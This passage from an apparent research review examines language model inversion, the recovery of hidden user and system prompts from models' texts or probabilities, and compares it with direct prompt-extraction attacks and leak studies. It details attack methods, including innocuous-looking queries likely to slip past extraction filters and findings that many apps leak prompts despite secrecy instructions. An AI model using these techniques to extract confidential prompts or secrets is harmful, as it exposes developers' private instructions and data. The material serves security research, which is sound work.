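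### Traces in unlikely tokens

Morris and colleagues think much of the information about distant words remains in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which are hard to estimate from sampled text. When they swapped one word of a Wikipedia text for a synonym, some binary digits of the stored probabilities changed far from the swap, even where the KL divergence had fallen to zero.

Suppose the swap raises one token's probability from one in a million to two in a million. The token's logprob rises by 0.69, which anyone reading logprobs would easily notice. But the change adds only about 0.0000003 to the KL divergence, and someone reading sampled text would need several million samples to detect it.

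The count of differing digits probably overstates how much useful information remains. It weights the last digit of a probability the same as the first, so a one percent change can add as much to the count as a doubling. The inverter, logit2text, apparently gained little from the finest digits. In a test with GPT-2 as the target, storing the probabilities in 32 bits instead of 16 raised its BLEU only from 38.5 to 39.7, which is within the margin of error.

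Morris and colleagues also hid parts of the distribution from a trained inverter. The inverter relied more on likely tokens than on unlikely ones, and the least likely tokens were only slightly more useful than a random selection of the same size. But it recovered prompts poorly until it had almost the whole distribution. The information seems to be spread thinly over thousands of tokens, most of which would never appear in a few dozen answers.

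### More texts and more varied texts

Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on 64 texts per prompt and then varied the number it received at test time. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it outperformed logit2text in cosine similarity with only two texts and in BLEU with 32. Increasing the number from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7 and lowered cosine similarity from 96.8 to 96.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enough texts together contain more information than one distribution. They add that a pre-trained model is easier to fine-tune on text than on logits, so an inverter might do better with text even if both contained the same information. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

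Both crossing points also depend on weak baselines. The baseline cosine similarity was lower than a language model scored by guessing from two examples. The baseline BLEU was 53.4, but the version of logit2text optimised for Llama 2 Chat had reached 58.3 in 2023. Output2prompt didn't reach 58.3 even with 256 texts, though the gap is within the margin of error. On these familiar prompts, 64 texts and one probability distribution are about equally useful to the inverters of 2023 and 2024.

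Output2prompt always had 64 texts in training, so it may have levelled off after 64 because it hadn't learned to use more. Further texts could still contain new information.

The variety of the texts matters too. At a temperature of 0, all 64 would be identical, and at higher temperatures unlikely tokens appear more often. Zhang and colleagues used 1.5, which raises the probability of " hill" in the "Once upon a" example from 1.7% to about 6%. About four of the 64 answers would then start with " hill", rather than about one.

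Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 1 reduced cosine similarity only from 96.7 to 94.7, but it left BLEU at 45.0, well below what logit2text achieves with one distribution. The rough equality between 64 texts and one distribution therefore holds only if the outsider can raise the temperature. Zhang and colleagues report results for only these two temperatures, so another setting may work better.

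### PILS against output2prompt

The 2025 results from Nazir and colleagues put probabilities well ahead, provided the inverter has distributions from many steps. This table shows exact-match rates for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Evidence for each hidden prompt | Inverter | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | PILS | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 64 sampled texts | Output2prompt | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
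| 64 distributions from one answer | PILS | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

One distribution was much less useful than 64 texts for recovering coding prompts, probably because the details of the task appear only later in the answer. With 64 distributions, PILS recovered more than three times as many of these prompts as output2prompt.

PILS also trained on about 200 million examples, more than 2,000 times as many as output2prompt's 90,000, so its 30-point lead on familiar prompts comes from both better evidence and more training. A fair test would train a text inverter on the same two million prompts and greedy answers that PILS used, but give it only the words. The text contains no information that the distributions lack, so any remaining gap would show how much the probabilities add in practice.

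With the raw Llama 2 7B, PILS had a smaller lead. It recovered 51.2% of familiar prompts from 32 distributions, while output2prompt recovered 41.0% from 64 texts of at most 32 tokens each. The gap may be smaller partly because the raw model repeats its prompt verbatim.

Texts and probabilities may also reveal different aspects of a prompt. With one distribution, PILS recovered slightly more of the chat model's familiar prompts exactly than output2prompt did, but output2prompt found more of the right words (a token F1 of 79.5 against 72.9). An answer usually mentions the subject of the request, but it may contain little evidence of how the user phrased it.

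The comparison also changes if the outsider pays for each query. When the interface doesn't return probabilities directly, the outsider can get far more information per query by collecting texts. Output2prompt needs 64 queries per hidden prompt, while PILS would need about 4.2 million to read 64 distributions by bisection.

### Information that inverters fail to use

A recovery rate is a lower limit on how much the evidence reveals, because a better inverter might recover more from the same evidence. Skapars and colleagues cite recent work showing that distinct inputs produce distinct hidden representations, and the log-ratios of one probability distribution normally determine the final hidden vector. In exact arithmetic, a single distribution could therefore be enough to identify the prompt, which would make any later ones redundant.

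Yet PILS recovered twice as many prompts from 64 distributions as from one. The later distributions must help either because rounding has erased part of what the first one contained, or because the inverter can extract the same information more easily from them. These experiments don't show how much each reason matters, though the small effect of 32-bit storage suggests rounding is not the main problem for logit2text.

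The form of the input may also matter. Nazir and colleagues suggest that one-step PILS outperforms standard logit2text because its input is a linear function of the target's hidden state, while logit2text's is a nonlinear one. However, the optimised version of logit2text does about as well as one-step PILS on familiar prompts, so better tuning can apparently close most of the gap.

Text can also contain more information about a prompt than a method extracts. When Skapars and colleagues tested very short random prompts, 50 tokens of greedy output left no false matches, but the search still found only about a sixth of the prompts. The text was apparently enough to identify most of the prompts, and the difficulty was in finding them.

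### Echoing

A model often repeats or paraphrases parts of its prompt as it answers. To see how this helps an inverter, Nazir and colleagues gave PILS increasing amounts of Llama 2 Chat's answer, from one step to 23, and recorded the probability PILS assigned to each token of the true prompt.

A few steps were enough to recover much of the prompt, but some words took more steps. PILS recovered "afraid" when the answer reached "fear", a paraphrase of it. It recovered "felt" when the answer reached "have", which doesn't repeat or paraphrase the missing word. In the two cases that Nazir and colleagues show, PILS recovered the whole prompt only after 22 and 18 steps, more than the 16 it was trained on. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show what share of the improvement comes from the answer echoing the prompt.

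Echoing explains why longer answers help, but not why probabilities should be more useful than text, since a text inverter can also use a repeated word. The "felt" example suggests one possible advantage of probabilities. The model may have given "felt" or a related word a higher probability at that step but output a different word. The distribution would then contain a clue to the prompt that the text lacks.

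Probabilities may also help show which words in an answer came from the prompt and which the model introduced. Gao and colleagues found that models are less uncertain about answer tokens that also appear in the prompt. If an answer contains Python code, a text inverter has to guess whether the user asked for Python. An unusually high probability for Python would be some evidence that the user did, though the probability might be just as high because the model usually writes Python anyway.

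### Raw models and chat models

Echoing may also explain a disagreement about chat training. The papers from 2023 to 2025 found that chat models were generally harder to invert than raw ones, while Suhail and colleagues found the opposite in 2026. The Llama 2 rows below give exact-match rates and the Qwen3 row gives BLEU:

| Target | Evidence | Test prompts | Raw model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
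| Llama 2 7B | One distribution | Instructions-2M | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 texts | Instructions-2M | 41.0% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 distributions | Alpaca Code | 34.6% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 distributions | Alpaca Code | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 distributions | Anthropic HH | 35.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | One text | ShareGPT | 40.6 | 63.1 |

With a single distribution, the difference between the raw and chat versions of Llama 2 is small and could be due to chance. Logit2text also recovered most kinds of personal detail about equally well from both. In one of the two collections of biographies, it recovered 87% of countries from the raw model and 84% from the chat model, and about 65% of nationalities from each. Chat training doesn't seem to remove much information about the prompt from the first distribution.

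The gap is much larger with 64 texts, even though the chat model's texts were twice as long. The two models therefore probably differ most in what they write. Nazir and colleagues argue that chat models are inherently harder to invert because their training discourages verbatim repetition. Paraphrasing would mainly hide the exact wording, which fits output2prompt's scores. Its cosine similarity was 96.7 for both versions of Llama 2, but its exact-match rate was almost twice as high for the raw version.

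But Nazir and colleagues' own results on coding prompts include an exception. With the same inverter, the chat model was harder to invert than the raw one after 16 steps but easier after 32. The chat model probably finishes restating the task in the later steps. Refusals, which are common on the Anthropic HH prompts, may never restate the prompt in full. Whether chat training protects a prompt may therefore depend on how much of it the model restates and how soon.

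Suhail and colleagues gave their inverter longer responses, so a late restatement of the request would have been less of a problem. Some of the answers they print restate the request closely. One user asks how to "reach out to competitors" to find their pricing strategies, and the answer opens by repeating that phrase. But the raw Qwen model does this too. Its answer about how option expiration affects share prices includes a heading that closely matches the user's wording, so echoing alone may not explain why the chat version was so much easier to invert.

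The choice of score is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper's "Exact" score is hard to interpret, but the chat version also scored higher on the other five measures, including cosine similarity (86.1 against 74.4). The 22-point gap in BLEU is several times larger than the stated margins of error.

The format of the answers may have contributed. One printed response from Qwen Chat to a request for an advertising campaign starts with "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take," which sounds like the user continuing the request. The advice comes afterwards. So the researchers may have given the chat model the prompt as plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the answer. If so, the model could have revealed more about the prompt than it would in an ordinary chat.

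The training data may also have favoured the chat version. The inverter learned mostly from texts that the target wrote after receiving a single token. The paper's example of such a text is a question about the health benefits of chocolate, much like one a user would ask. If the chat version of Qwen produced more questions followed by answers than the raw version did, its inverter would have trained on more examples resembling the actual task. The 400 prompts used for fine-tuning came from conversations with ChatGPT, and a chat model probably answers such requests more consistently than a raw model, which would help an inverter fine-tuned on so few examples.

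The Llama 2 and Qwen3 experiments differ in all these respects, so they don't show which difference reversed the result. A direct test would apply the same inverters to both pairs of models, with the same prompts and answer lengths and the normal chat format. Researchers could then group the prompts by how many of their words appear early in the answer. If echoing is the main cause, the gap between raw and chat models should mostly disappear within each group.

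## Using an inverter on a model it was not trained on

To train an inverter, researchers need many outputs from the target model, each paired with the prompt that produced it. Output2prompt used 1.9 million answers, and PILS used 16 steps of probabilities for each of two million prompts. Collecting this much data from a commercial model may be too expensive. Someone who can reach the model only through an app may be unable to collect it, because the app adds its own hidden text to every request. The provider may also replace the model within months. These problems would matter much less if an inverter trained on one model, the source, also worked on others without further training, which researchers call transfer.

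### Larger versions of the same model

Morris and colleagues trained logit2text on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and tested it on the 13B and 70B versions. The table gives token F1:

| Type | Tested on | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7B (source) | 77.7 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| Raw | 13B | 54.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| Raw | 70B | 53.0 | 52.1 | 44.8 |
| Chat | 7B (source) | 75.8 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
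| Chat | 13B | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Chat | 70B | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

Almost all of the drop in performance comes from switching to a different model, since the 70B version was no harder to invert than the 13B one. The three sizes share a vocabulary, so the inverter can take their distributions as input without conversion. But each has its own weights, so the same prompt produces different probabilities in each.

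Morris and colleagues write that inversions "transfer reasonably well", but Suhail and colleagues call the same transfer poor. The results don't support Morris and colleagues' claim that inversions transfer best on coding prompts, which scored lower than familiar prompts on every new target and lost more than the Anthropic HH prompts did. Zhang and colleagues also say that logit2text does not transfer well, and attribute this to differences in vocabulary size. Such differences would prevent logit2text from taking another family's distributions as input at all, but they can't explain the losses within Llama 2.

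"Poor" seems the better description for the chat versions. On coding prompts, the transferred inverter did about as well as the best extraction string did on the 7B chat model (36.8). On familiar prompts, it did better than the best string (32.9). Morris and colleagues report only token F1 for these tests, so it is unclear whether the inverter recovered any prompts exactly.

### Converting between vocabularies

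Nazir and colleagues developed a way to use PILS on a model with a different vocabulary. It translates the target's probabilities into a hidden vector that the source might have produced:

1. List the tokens that both vocabularies contain. There must be more than D of them, where D is the length of the source's hidden vector (4,096 for Llama 2 7B).
2. Read the target's logprobs for the shared tokens, ℓ_shr, at each generation step.
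3. Take the rows of the source's unembedding matrix for those tokens, *W*_shr, and find the vector *x* that minimises the sum of squared differences between *W*_shr*x* and ℓ_shr. This is a least-squares problem.
4. Treat *x* as a hidden vector of the source, compute the distribution softmax(*Wx*) over the source's whole vocabulary, and give its log-ratios to the inverter.

The procedure needs the source's weights but not the target's. Several popular models share enough tokens with Llama 2:

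| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens shared with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 32,768 | 24,184 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 13,324 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 9,651 |
| OLMo | 100,278 | 9,580 |

Nazir and colleagues tested the method on only one of these, Mistral, which has by far the largest overlap. Finding the logprobs of all 24,184 shared tokens by bisection would take about 387,000 queries per generation step, nearly six times as many as PILS needs on the model it was trained on. A subset of the tokens might be enough.

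The equation in the third step also has a possible flaw. It fits *Wx* to logprobs, but *Wh* gives logits, which differ from logprobs by a constant. In the four-token model from the theory section, the hidden vector (2, 1) gives logprobs of −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49. Fitting *Wx* to these numbers gives *x* ≈ (−1.49, −0.16), which makes token 2 the most likely instead of token 3, even though the source and the target are the same model. Adding an unknown constant to the equation, so that *Wx* + *b* is fitted to the logprobs, recovers (2, 1) exactly. In a real model, *Wx* has thousands of dimensions to work with and may fit most of the constant, so the error could be small. Running the conversion from Llama 2 7B to itself would measure it.

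Nazir and colleagues tested their 16-step inverter on Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B Instruct. These are token F1 scores:

| Tested on | Inverter | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (source) | PILS | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | PILS | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Logit2text | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PILS | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
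| Mistral 7B Instruct | Output2prompt | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

On Mistral, output2prompt beat PILS by 17 to 27 points, although PILS had scored higher on all three sets of prompts when both were tested on the model they were trained on. PILS even scored below logit2text on the Anthropic HH prompts to Llama 2 13B.

### Why probabilities transfer worse than text

Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learns features specific to the model it was trained on, which they call target specificity. These features help it invert that model but cause errors on others. Text contains less information than probabilities, so a text inverter has to rely on more general patterns. For example, most models will answer "Bogotá" when asked for the capital of Colombia, but the exact probability each model gives some unrelated token after that question depends on the details of its training.

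The conversion could also have caused the loss. Another model's distributions almost never fit the source's low-dimensional subspace exactly, and the least-squares step discards whatever doesn't fit. But logit2text takes Llama 2 13B's distributions as input without conversion, and its performance dropped almost as much on familiar prompts, so target specificity is the more likely explanation for that model. On Mistral, the conversion may account for more of the loss.

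Further evidence comes from *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, which also tested text inverters trained on Llama 2 7B Chat on the 13B version:

| Inverter | Evidence per prompt | Token F1 on 7B Chat | Token F1 on 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2text | One distribution | 75.8 | 43.6 |
| PILS | 16 distributions | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| Output2prompt, retrained | One text | 60.2 | 59.4 |
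| Inv2A | One text | 65.9 | 64.5 |

The text inverters lost about one point, while the probability inverters lost more than 30. The first two rows use Instructions-2M and the last two show averages over eight datasets, but the difference in prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The amount of training is a more serious confounder. Logit2text and PILS each trained on roughly two million prompts, going through them 100 times, while the text inverters trained on far fewer examples. That much training on a single source could make any inverter more specialised. Researchers could check this by saving copies of PILS during training and testing each on Mistral. If the early copies transferred better than the final one, long training would be at least part of the cause.

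### Text inverters on other families

Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt, trained on Llama 2 7B Chat, on three models from other companies, with 1,000 prompts and 64 answers to each:

| Tested on | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (source) | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.0 | 33.4 | 9.0% | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 93.4 | 32.4 | 7.0% | 61.0 |
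| Gemma 2B | 92.4 | 31.0 | 6.1% | 57.7 |

They describe this as transfer "with little loss in performance", citing cosine similarities above 92. But exact match fell by more than half. Their own baseline, a language model guessing from two examples, had a cosine similarity of 94.1 and a token F1 of 61.2 on Llama 2 Chat. The comparison is rough because the baseline was tested on a different target and apparently on only about 50 prompts, but it suggests that a transferred inverter may not do much better than a general language model with no special training.

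The quality of the recovered prompts varies across the printed examples. From Gemma's answers about the Japanese god of the sea, output2prompt produced a multiple-choice question with the options Poseidon, "Otsunami", "Ichi" and sea serpent. However, it recovered a question about cleaning a dirty pan better from the answers of GPT-3.5, Gemma and Mistral than from those of Llama, the model it was trained on. Only the version from Llama left out the dry towel. The other models' answers probably mentioned the towel more often, so answers from a model the inverter has never seen can still reveal more about a particular prompt.

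*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* compares two transferred inverters with GPT-4o, which guessed the prompt after seeing four examples. Each cell gives BLEU on familiar datasets, then on Anthropic HH:

| Tested on | Output2prompt | Inv2A | GPT-4o's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 35.0 / 12.4 | 40.4 / 30.4 | 29.5 / 29.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 / 8.3 | 29.9 / 20.3 | 20.7 / 19.2 |
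| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 / 9.7 | 29.4 / 16.4 | 19.4 / 13.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.7 / 6.0 | 27.0 / 11.5 | 15.3 / 10.1 |

On familiar types of prompt, both inverters beat GPT-4o on all four models. When the type of prompt was also new, GPT-4o beat output2prompt on all four and came within three points of Inv2A. An outsider facing an unfamiliar model and unfamiliar prompts might therefore do nearly as well by asking a strong language model to guess the prompt as by using Inv2A.

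The researchers attribute the transfer to similarities between models' answers, especially within a family. Output2prompt lost more on Qwen2 than on any Llama model, but one model from another family is little evidence for a general rule. They also say they plugged Inv2A's trained encoder directly into each new model. This is puzzling, because the encoder's vectors must be the same length as the decoder's, and not all these models use the same length. If Llama 2 7B remained the decoder, the method would not need the new target's weights, which would make it more useful to outsiders.

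### System prompts on larger models

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of output2prompt on GPT-3.5's answers under synthetic system prompts and tested it on four other models, with 200 prompts each:

| Tested on | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (source) | 98.2 | 37.2 | 74.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 98.4 | 36.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 97.9 | 30.6 | 69.2 |
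| GPT-4 | 97.2 | 20.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen1.5 110B Chat | 97.3 | 12.6 | 52.6 |

The inverter's BLEU score barely fell on Mixtral but dropped by two-thirds on Qwen. This drop hardly shows in cosine similarity, which is even slightly higher for Qwen than for GPT-4. Although GPT-4 comes from the same company as the model the inverter was trained on, it scored lower than both Mixtral and Llama 3.

These scores probably overstate how well the inverter would do on a real assistant. The synthetic prompts share a template, which the inverter can reproduce no matter which model gave the answers. The outsider also chooses the questions, and asking every model for the same kinds of short lists may make their answers more alike than they would be in ordinary conversation.

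### From a small Qwen model to GPT-4o

Transfer is especially important for the previous-token inverter because its training texts each start from a single token, which commercial chat interfaces normally do not allow. Suhail and colleagues trained it on Qwen3-0.6B Chat and applied it to GPT-4o's answers to 100 ShareGPT prompts. They split each answer into Qwen's tokens for the inverter, then sent the recovered prompts to GPT-4o and compared its new answers with the originals.

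They report that exact recovery became substantially worse for both prompts and answers, and attribute this to differences in architecture and tokenizer. BERT F1, which compares meaning, was 82.3 for prompts and 84.5 for answers on GPT-4o, compared with 80.7 and 85.5 on Qwen itself. The prompt score was slightly higher on GPT-4o even though the inverter recovered the prompts' wording much less accurately. BERT F1 is therefore weak support for the claim that one inverter can work on many models without retraining.

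The lower scores on Llama 2 7B Chat show the same pattern. A Qwen-based inverter had a token F1 of 12 on Llama's answers, compared with 64 on Qwen's own, but its cosine similarity was nearly the same, at 84 compared with 86. It is unclear whether Suhail and colleagues retrained the inverter for Llama, so this may not be a test of transfer.

### Newer models and fine-tuned versions

No published test appears to cover transfer to a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest targets in these experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, were both released in 2024. Qwen3 came out in 2025, but Suhail and colleagues used it as the source.

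No one seems to have directly tested transfer between fine-tuned versions of one base model either, even though companies often fine-tune open-weight models. Probability inverters might transfer better between fine-tuned versions than between model sizes. If fine-tuning leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged, the log-ratios have the same relationship to the hidden vector in both versions, and PILS needs no conversion. But fine-tuning can still change the hidden vector a prompt produces, so the inverter could fail. Morris and colleagues trained separate inverters for the raw and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, as did Nazir and colleagues, so running each inverter on the other version would be an easy first test.

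## Recovering system prompts, real and synthetic

Most of the recovery rates so far are for short user prompts, but the prompts that deployed assistants conceal are mostly system prompts. Researchers have also tested output2prompt, PILS and Inv2A on system prompts. The inverters usually identify what an assistant is for, but they recover much less of the wording than with user prompts and often miss specific rules.

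### Sixty-four answers from four requests

To recover a system prompt, Zhang and colleagues send the assistant four ordinary requests: 16 short sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 sentences comparing it with ChatGPT. The assistant writes each list in one conversation, which keeps it from repeating itself. The inverter reads the 64 items as separate texts and writes a prompt of up to 256 tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 25,000 synthetic system prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the target.

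Four requests cost almost nothing, and a filter that looks for prompt extraction attempts would probably let them through. But all four ask the assistant about itself, so the answers are not a neutral sample of its behaviour. They are partly the model's own summary of its instructions, so the method still depends on the model describing its role.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that inversion can work on an app that accepts only questions from a fixed list, but they don't test this. A customer-service app's list is unlikely to include a request for 16 sentences comparing the service with ChatGPT, and answers to questions about refunds or deliveries might reveal much less about the prompt.

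### Synthetic and real prompts

The table shows how output2prompt did on three collections, with GPT-3.5 as the target:

| Test prompts | Examples used for fine-tuning | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic GPTs | 0 | 98.1 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 0 | 83.9 | 2.1 | 28.8 |
| Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts | 50 | 92.0 | 14.7 | 47.9 |
| Real GPTs | 0 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 37.6 |
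| Real GPTs | 50 | 88.8 | 5.6 | 36.3 |

BLEU is almost six times as high on the synthetic prompts as on the 29 real ones. The main reason is probably that the synthetic prompts share a template, which the inverter learned in training. After the opening words "GPT Description:", most of the printed examples introduce a "specialized GPT", list what it is "equipped" to do and include a sentence beginning with "Whether".

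Even unrelated synthetic prompts share many words. One describes an adviser on SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces, and another describes a brainstorming coach called Unlock Brilliance. The shortest versions of these two prompts, at 67 and 65 words, have 21 words in common, which gives a word-level F1 of 0.32.

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, a retrained logit2text had a token F1 of 41.8 on synthetic prompts, but GPT-4o judged only 21.6% of its recoveries similar to the originals. An inverter can apparently get 30 to 40 points from the template and common English words while learning little about the app. Output2prompt scored 73.8 on the synthetic prompts, far above that range, so it does recover content beyond the template and common words. Its score of 37.6 on real prompts is close to logit2text's on synthetic ones, but real prompts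 share less wording, so the same score is harder to reach on them.

A mismatch in format explains some of the low scores on the Awesome prompts. One prompt asks for a car expert who can diagnose problems "both visually & within engine parts", and mentions a lack of oil and records of fuel consumption. Without fine-tuning, output2prompt recovered all these details but put them in a "GPT Description" more than twice as long as the original. Fine-tuning on 50 Awesome prompts taught it their usual length and opening, and BLEU rose from 2.1 to 14.7.

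Fine-tuning on 50 real prompts didn't help, perhaps because those prompts have no common format to learn. One of them is for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. It gives the assistant a name and a list of tasks, and tells it to turn away questions unrelated to software, follow Microsoft's content policies, avoid violating copyright and plan its code in pseudocode first. Output2prompt recovered the name and several tasks. The fine-tuned version found more tasks, such as answering questions about the code editor VS Code, but neither version included any of those four rules. Copilot was a well-known product, so GPT-3.5 may have described it partly from memory.

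The test on "real GPTs" was less realistic than the name suggests, because Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts of GPT Store apps to GPT-3.5 through its API instead of querying the apps themselves, which ran on GPT-4. One of the prompts they print breaks off mid-sentence, apparently at the inverter's 256-token limit, so the scores may cover only the beginnings of longer prompts.

### PILS and Inv2A

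Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on the same two collections of human-written prompts, with Llama 2 7B Chat as the target. They asked the assistant one question, "Who are you?", and gave PILS the probabilities from 64 steps of the answer. The inverter had trained on the mostly short requests in Instructions-2M. They then fine-tuned it on 50 examples from each collection. To avoid overfitting, they adjusted only the attention layers of its encoder. The table gives token F1:

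| Target | Inverter | Fine-tuned | Awesome prompts | GPT Store prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Output2prompt | No | 25.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | PILS | No | 38.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | PILS | Yes | 50.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Output2prompt | Yes | 47.9 | 36.3 |

The same version of PILS had a token F1 of 88.9 on familiar user prompts, more than twice its score on system prompts before fine-tuning. It clearly beat output2prompt on the Awesome prompts, but its two-point lead on the Store prompts is within the margin of error. The two fine-tuned inverters had different targets, so their scores don't show which method is better.

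Training on fifty Store prompts raised PILS's score by almost ten points but did not improve output2prompt's. PILS may have had more to learn, since output2prompt had already been trained on thousands of system prompts. Adjusting only part of the inverter may also have helped. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 29 test prompts and the standard errors were two to three points. Nazir and colleagues expect that a large, varied collection of human-written system prompts would improve recovery much more.

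Inv2A has been tested only on synthetic system prompts. Its researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat as the target and collected eight answers per prompt:

| Inverter | BLEU | Token F1 | GPT-4o judges the prompts similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inv2A | 24.3 | 53.3 | 94.2% |
| Output2prompt, retrained | 21.3 | 49.9 | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o guessing from four examples | 11.0 | 42.0 | 72.8% |

The retrained output2prompt had a much lower BLEU than the original's 36.8, but it had an eighth as many input answers, fewer training prompts and a different target. Inv2A also recovered two of the 500 test prompts word for word, which is surprising given its average F1 of 53. Those two prompts may have been unusually short or nearly identical to prompts in the training data.

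### Why system prompts are harder

Real system prompts can be far longer than any in these experiments. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, disclosed instructions of 6,973 tokens, about 27 times the longest prompt output2prompt can produce. For longer synthetic prompts, output2prompt produces a summary. This works tolerably when a description makes the same point in several ways, but a real prompt may contain dozens of separate rules, and a summary would omit most of them.

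A single answer also reflects only some of the instructions. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* notes that a system prompt may set the assistant's role, tone and area of knowledge at once. Many rules apply only in certain situations. For example, the Copilot prompt's rule about unrelated questions matters only when someone asks one. Another real prompt tells the assistant to reply in the language of the question, and questions asked only in English would not reveal that rule. An outsider could discover such rules by asking more varied questions, but output2prompt and PILS use the same few questions for every assistant.

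The historian who becomes a futurist when the user types CHANGE is an extreme case, because more answers to ordinary questions would mostly add evidence of the historian. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limitation in principle and report no test of it. The assistant might reveal its second role if a user asked in what situations the assistant would be useful.

Probabilities could in principle reveal more here, because the futurist instructions are in the prompt even when nobody types the keyword, and they can affect the probabilities of unlikely tokens without changing the visible answer. It is an open question whether PILS could recover the instructions from those changes. PILS would probably need training examples with conditional instructions.

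Nazir and colleagues suggest instead that the scores are low because later training discourages models from revealing their system prompts. This can't explain the gap between synthetic and real prompts in the output2prompt experiments, because GPT-3.5 was the target for both. It also fits poorly with the results of adversarial extraction, since Llama 2 7B Chat revealed most of the Awesome prompts when asked for them directly.

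### Asking for the prompt instead

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested extraction on 11 models. They sent up to 105 queries for each hidden prompt, then used a second model to pick the most credible reply, based on how well the replies agreed with one another. The table shows their results on the Awesome prompts next to the best inverter's score for the same target:

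| Target | Extraction recovers every sentence | Extraction recovers at least 90% of the tokens | Best inverter's token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 14.4% | 76.5% | 50.7 (PILS) |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.8% | 81.0% | 47.9 (output2prompt) |
| GPT-4 | 68.0% | 94.1% | – |

Extraction clearly does better, even though the measures differ. The extraction columns count prompts and ignore any extra text in the reply, while F1 penalises extra text. But a recovery with an F1 of 50 would have to be more than two and a half times as long as the original to contain 90% of its tokens.

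These rates seem to contradict the output2prompt paper, where none of 27 extraction queries, some from the same earlier study, recovered any user prompt exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. The scoring may explain part of the difference. In an example from that paper, the model repeats a synthetic system prompt almost in full but leaves out its heading and adds a polite opening sentence. A strict comparison counts this as a failure, although the outsider has learned everything of substance.

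Secrecy instructions can also affect whether a prompt is recovered. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito did not tell the models in their main tests to protect the prompt. In the example from the output2prompt paper, adding one sentence made Llama 2 7B Chat refuse. But Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito also adapted their queries for commercial services, some of which had secrecy instructions, and obtained consistent texts from Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3 Sonnet.

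They could check the extracted Claude prompt against a public version of the real one. The two matched closely, but the extracted text lacked three sentences and had one extra. Several attempts produced the same differences, so they think the prompt may have changed in the days between its publication and their test. In their controlled tests, agreement between replies was also a good sign that an extraction was correct, and high-confidence extractions were correct more than 90% of the time for most models. The published inverters have no comparable check.

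Extraction still works on many current systems, although the evidence varies in quality. Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they tested, but they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar texts. They did not compare those texts with the real prompts. A model reached directly through an API may have no system prompt, and could still meet this criterion by describing its trained values consistently.

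*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. It is a capture-the-flag study. In this format, an attacker normally tries to obtain a planted secret, which makes success easier to verify. However, the overall figure in the title doesn't show how the strongest models did, and a model can leak a secret without revealing the rest of its prompt.

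*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about deployed assistants. It found that more than 80% of the apps on each platform leaked content from their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose apps leaked had included instructions against disclosure. Of the leaked prompts, 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and 1.6% contained access secrets such as API keys. An inverter would be unlikely to recover an API key because the key barely affects the answers.

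## Tests of defenses

Morris and colleagues tested the first defenses against inversion in 2023 by changing how the raw Llama 2 7B samples text. They raised and lowered the temperature, and they cut off unlikely tokens with top-K sampling, which keeps only the K most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. They then gave the altered distributions to logit2text, apparently without retraining it.

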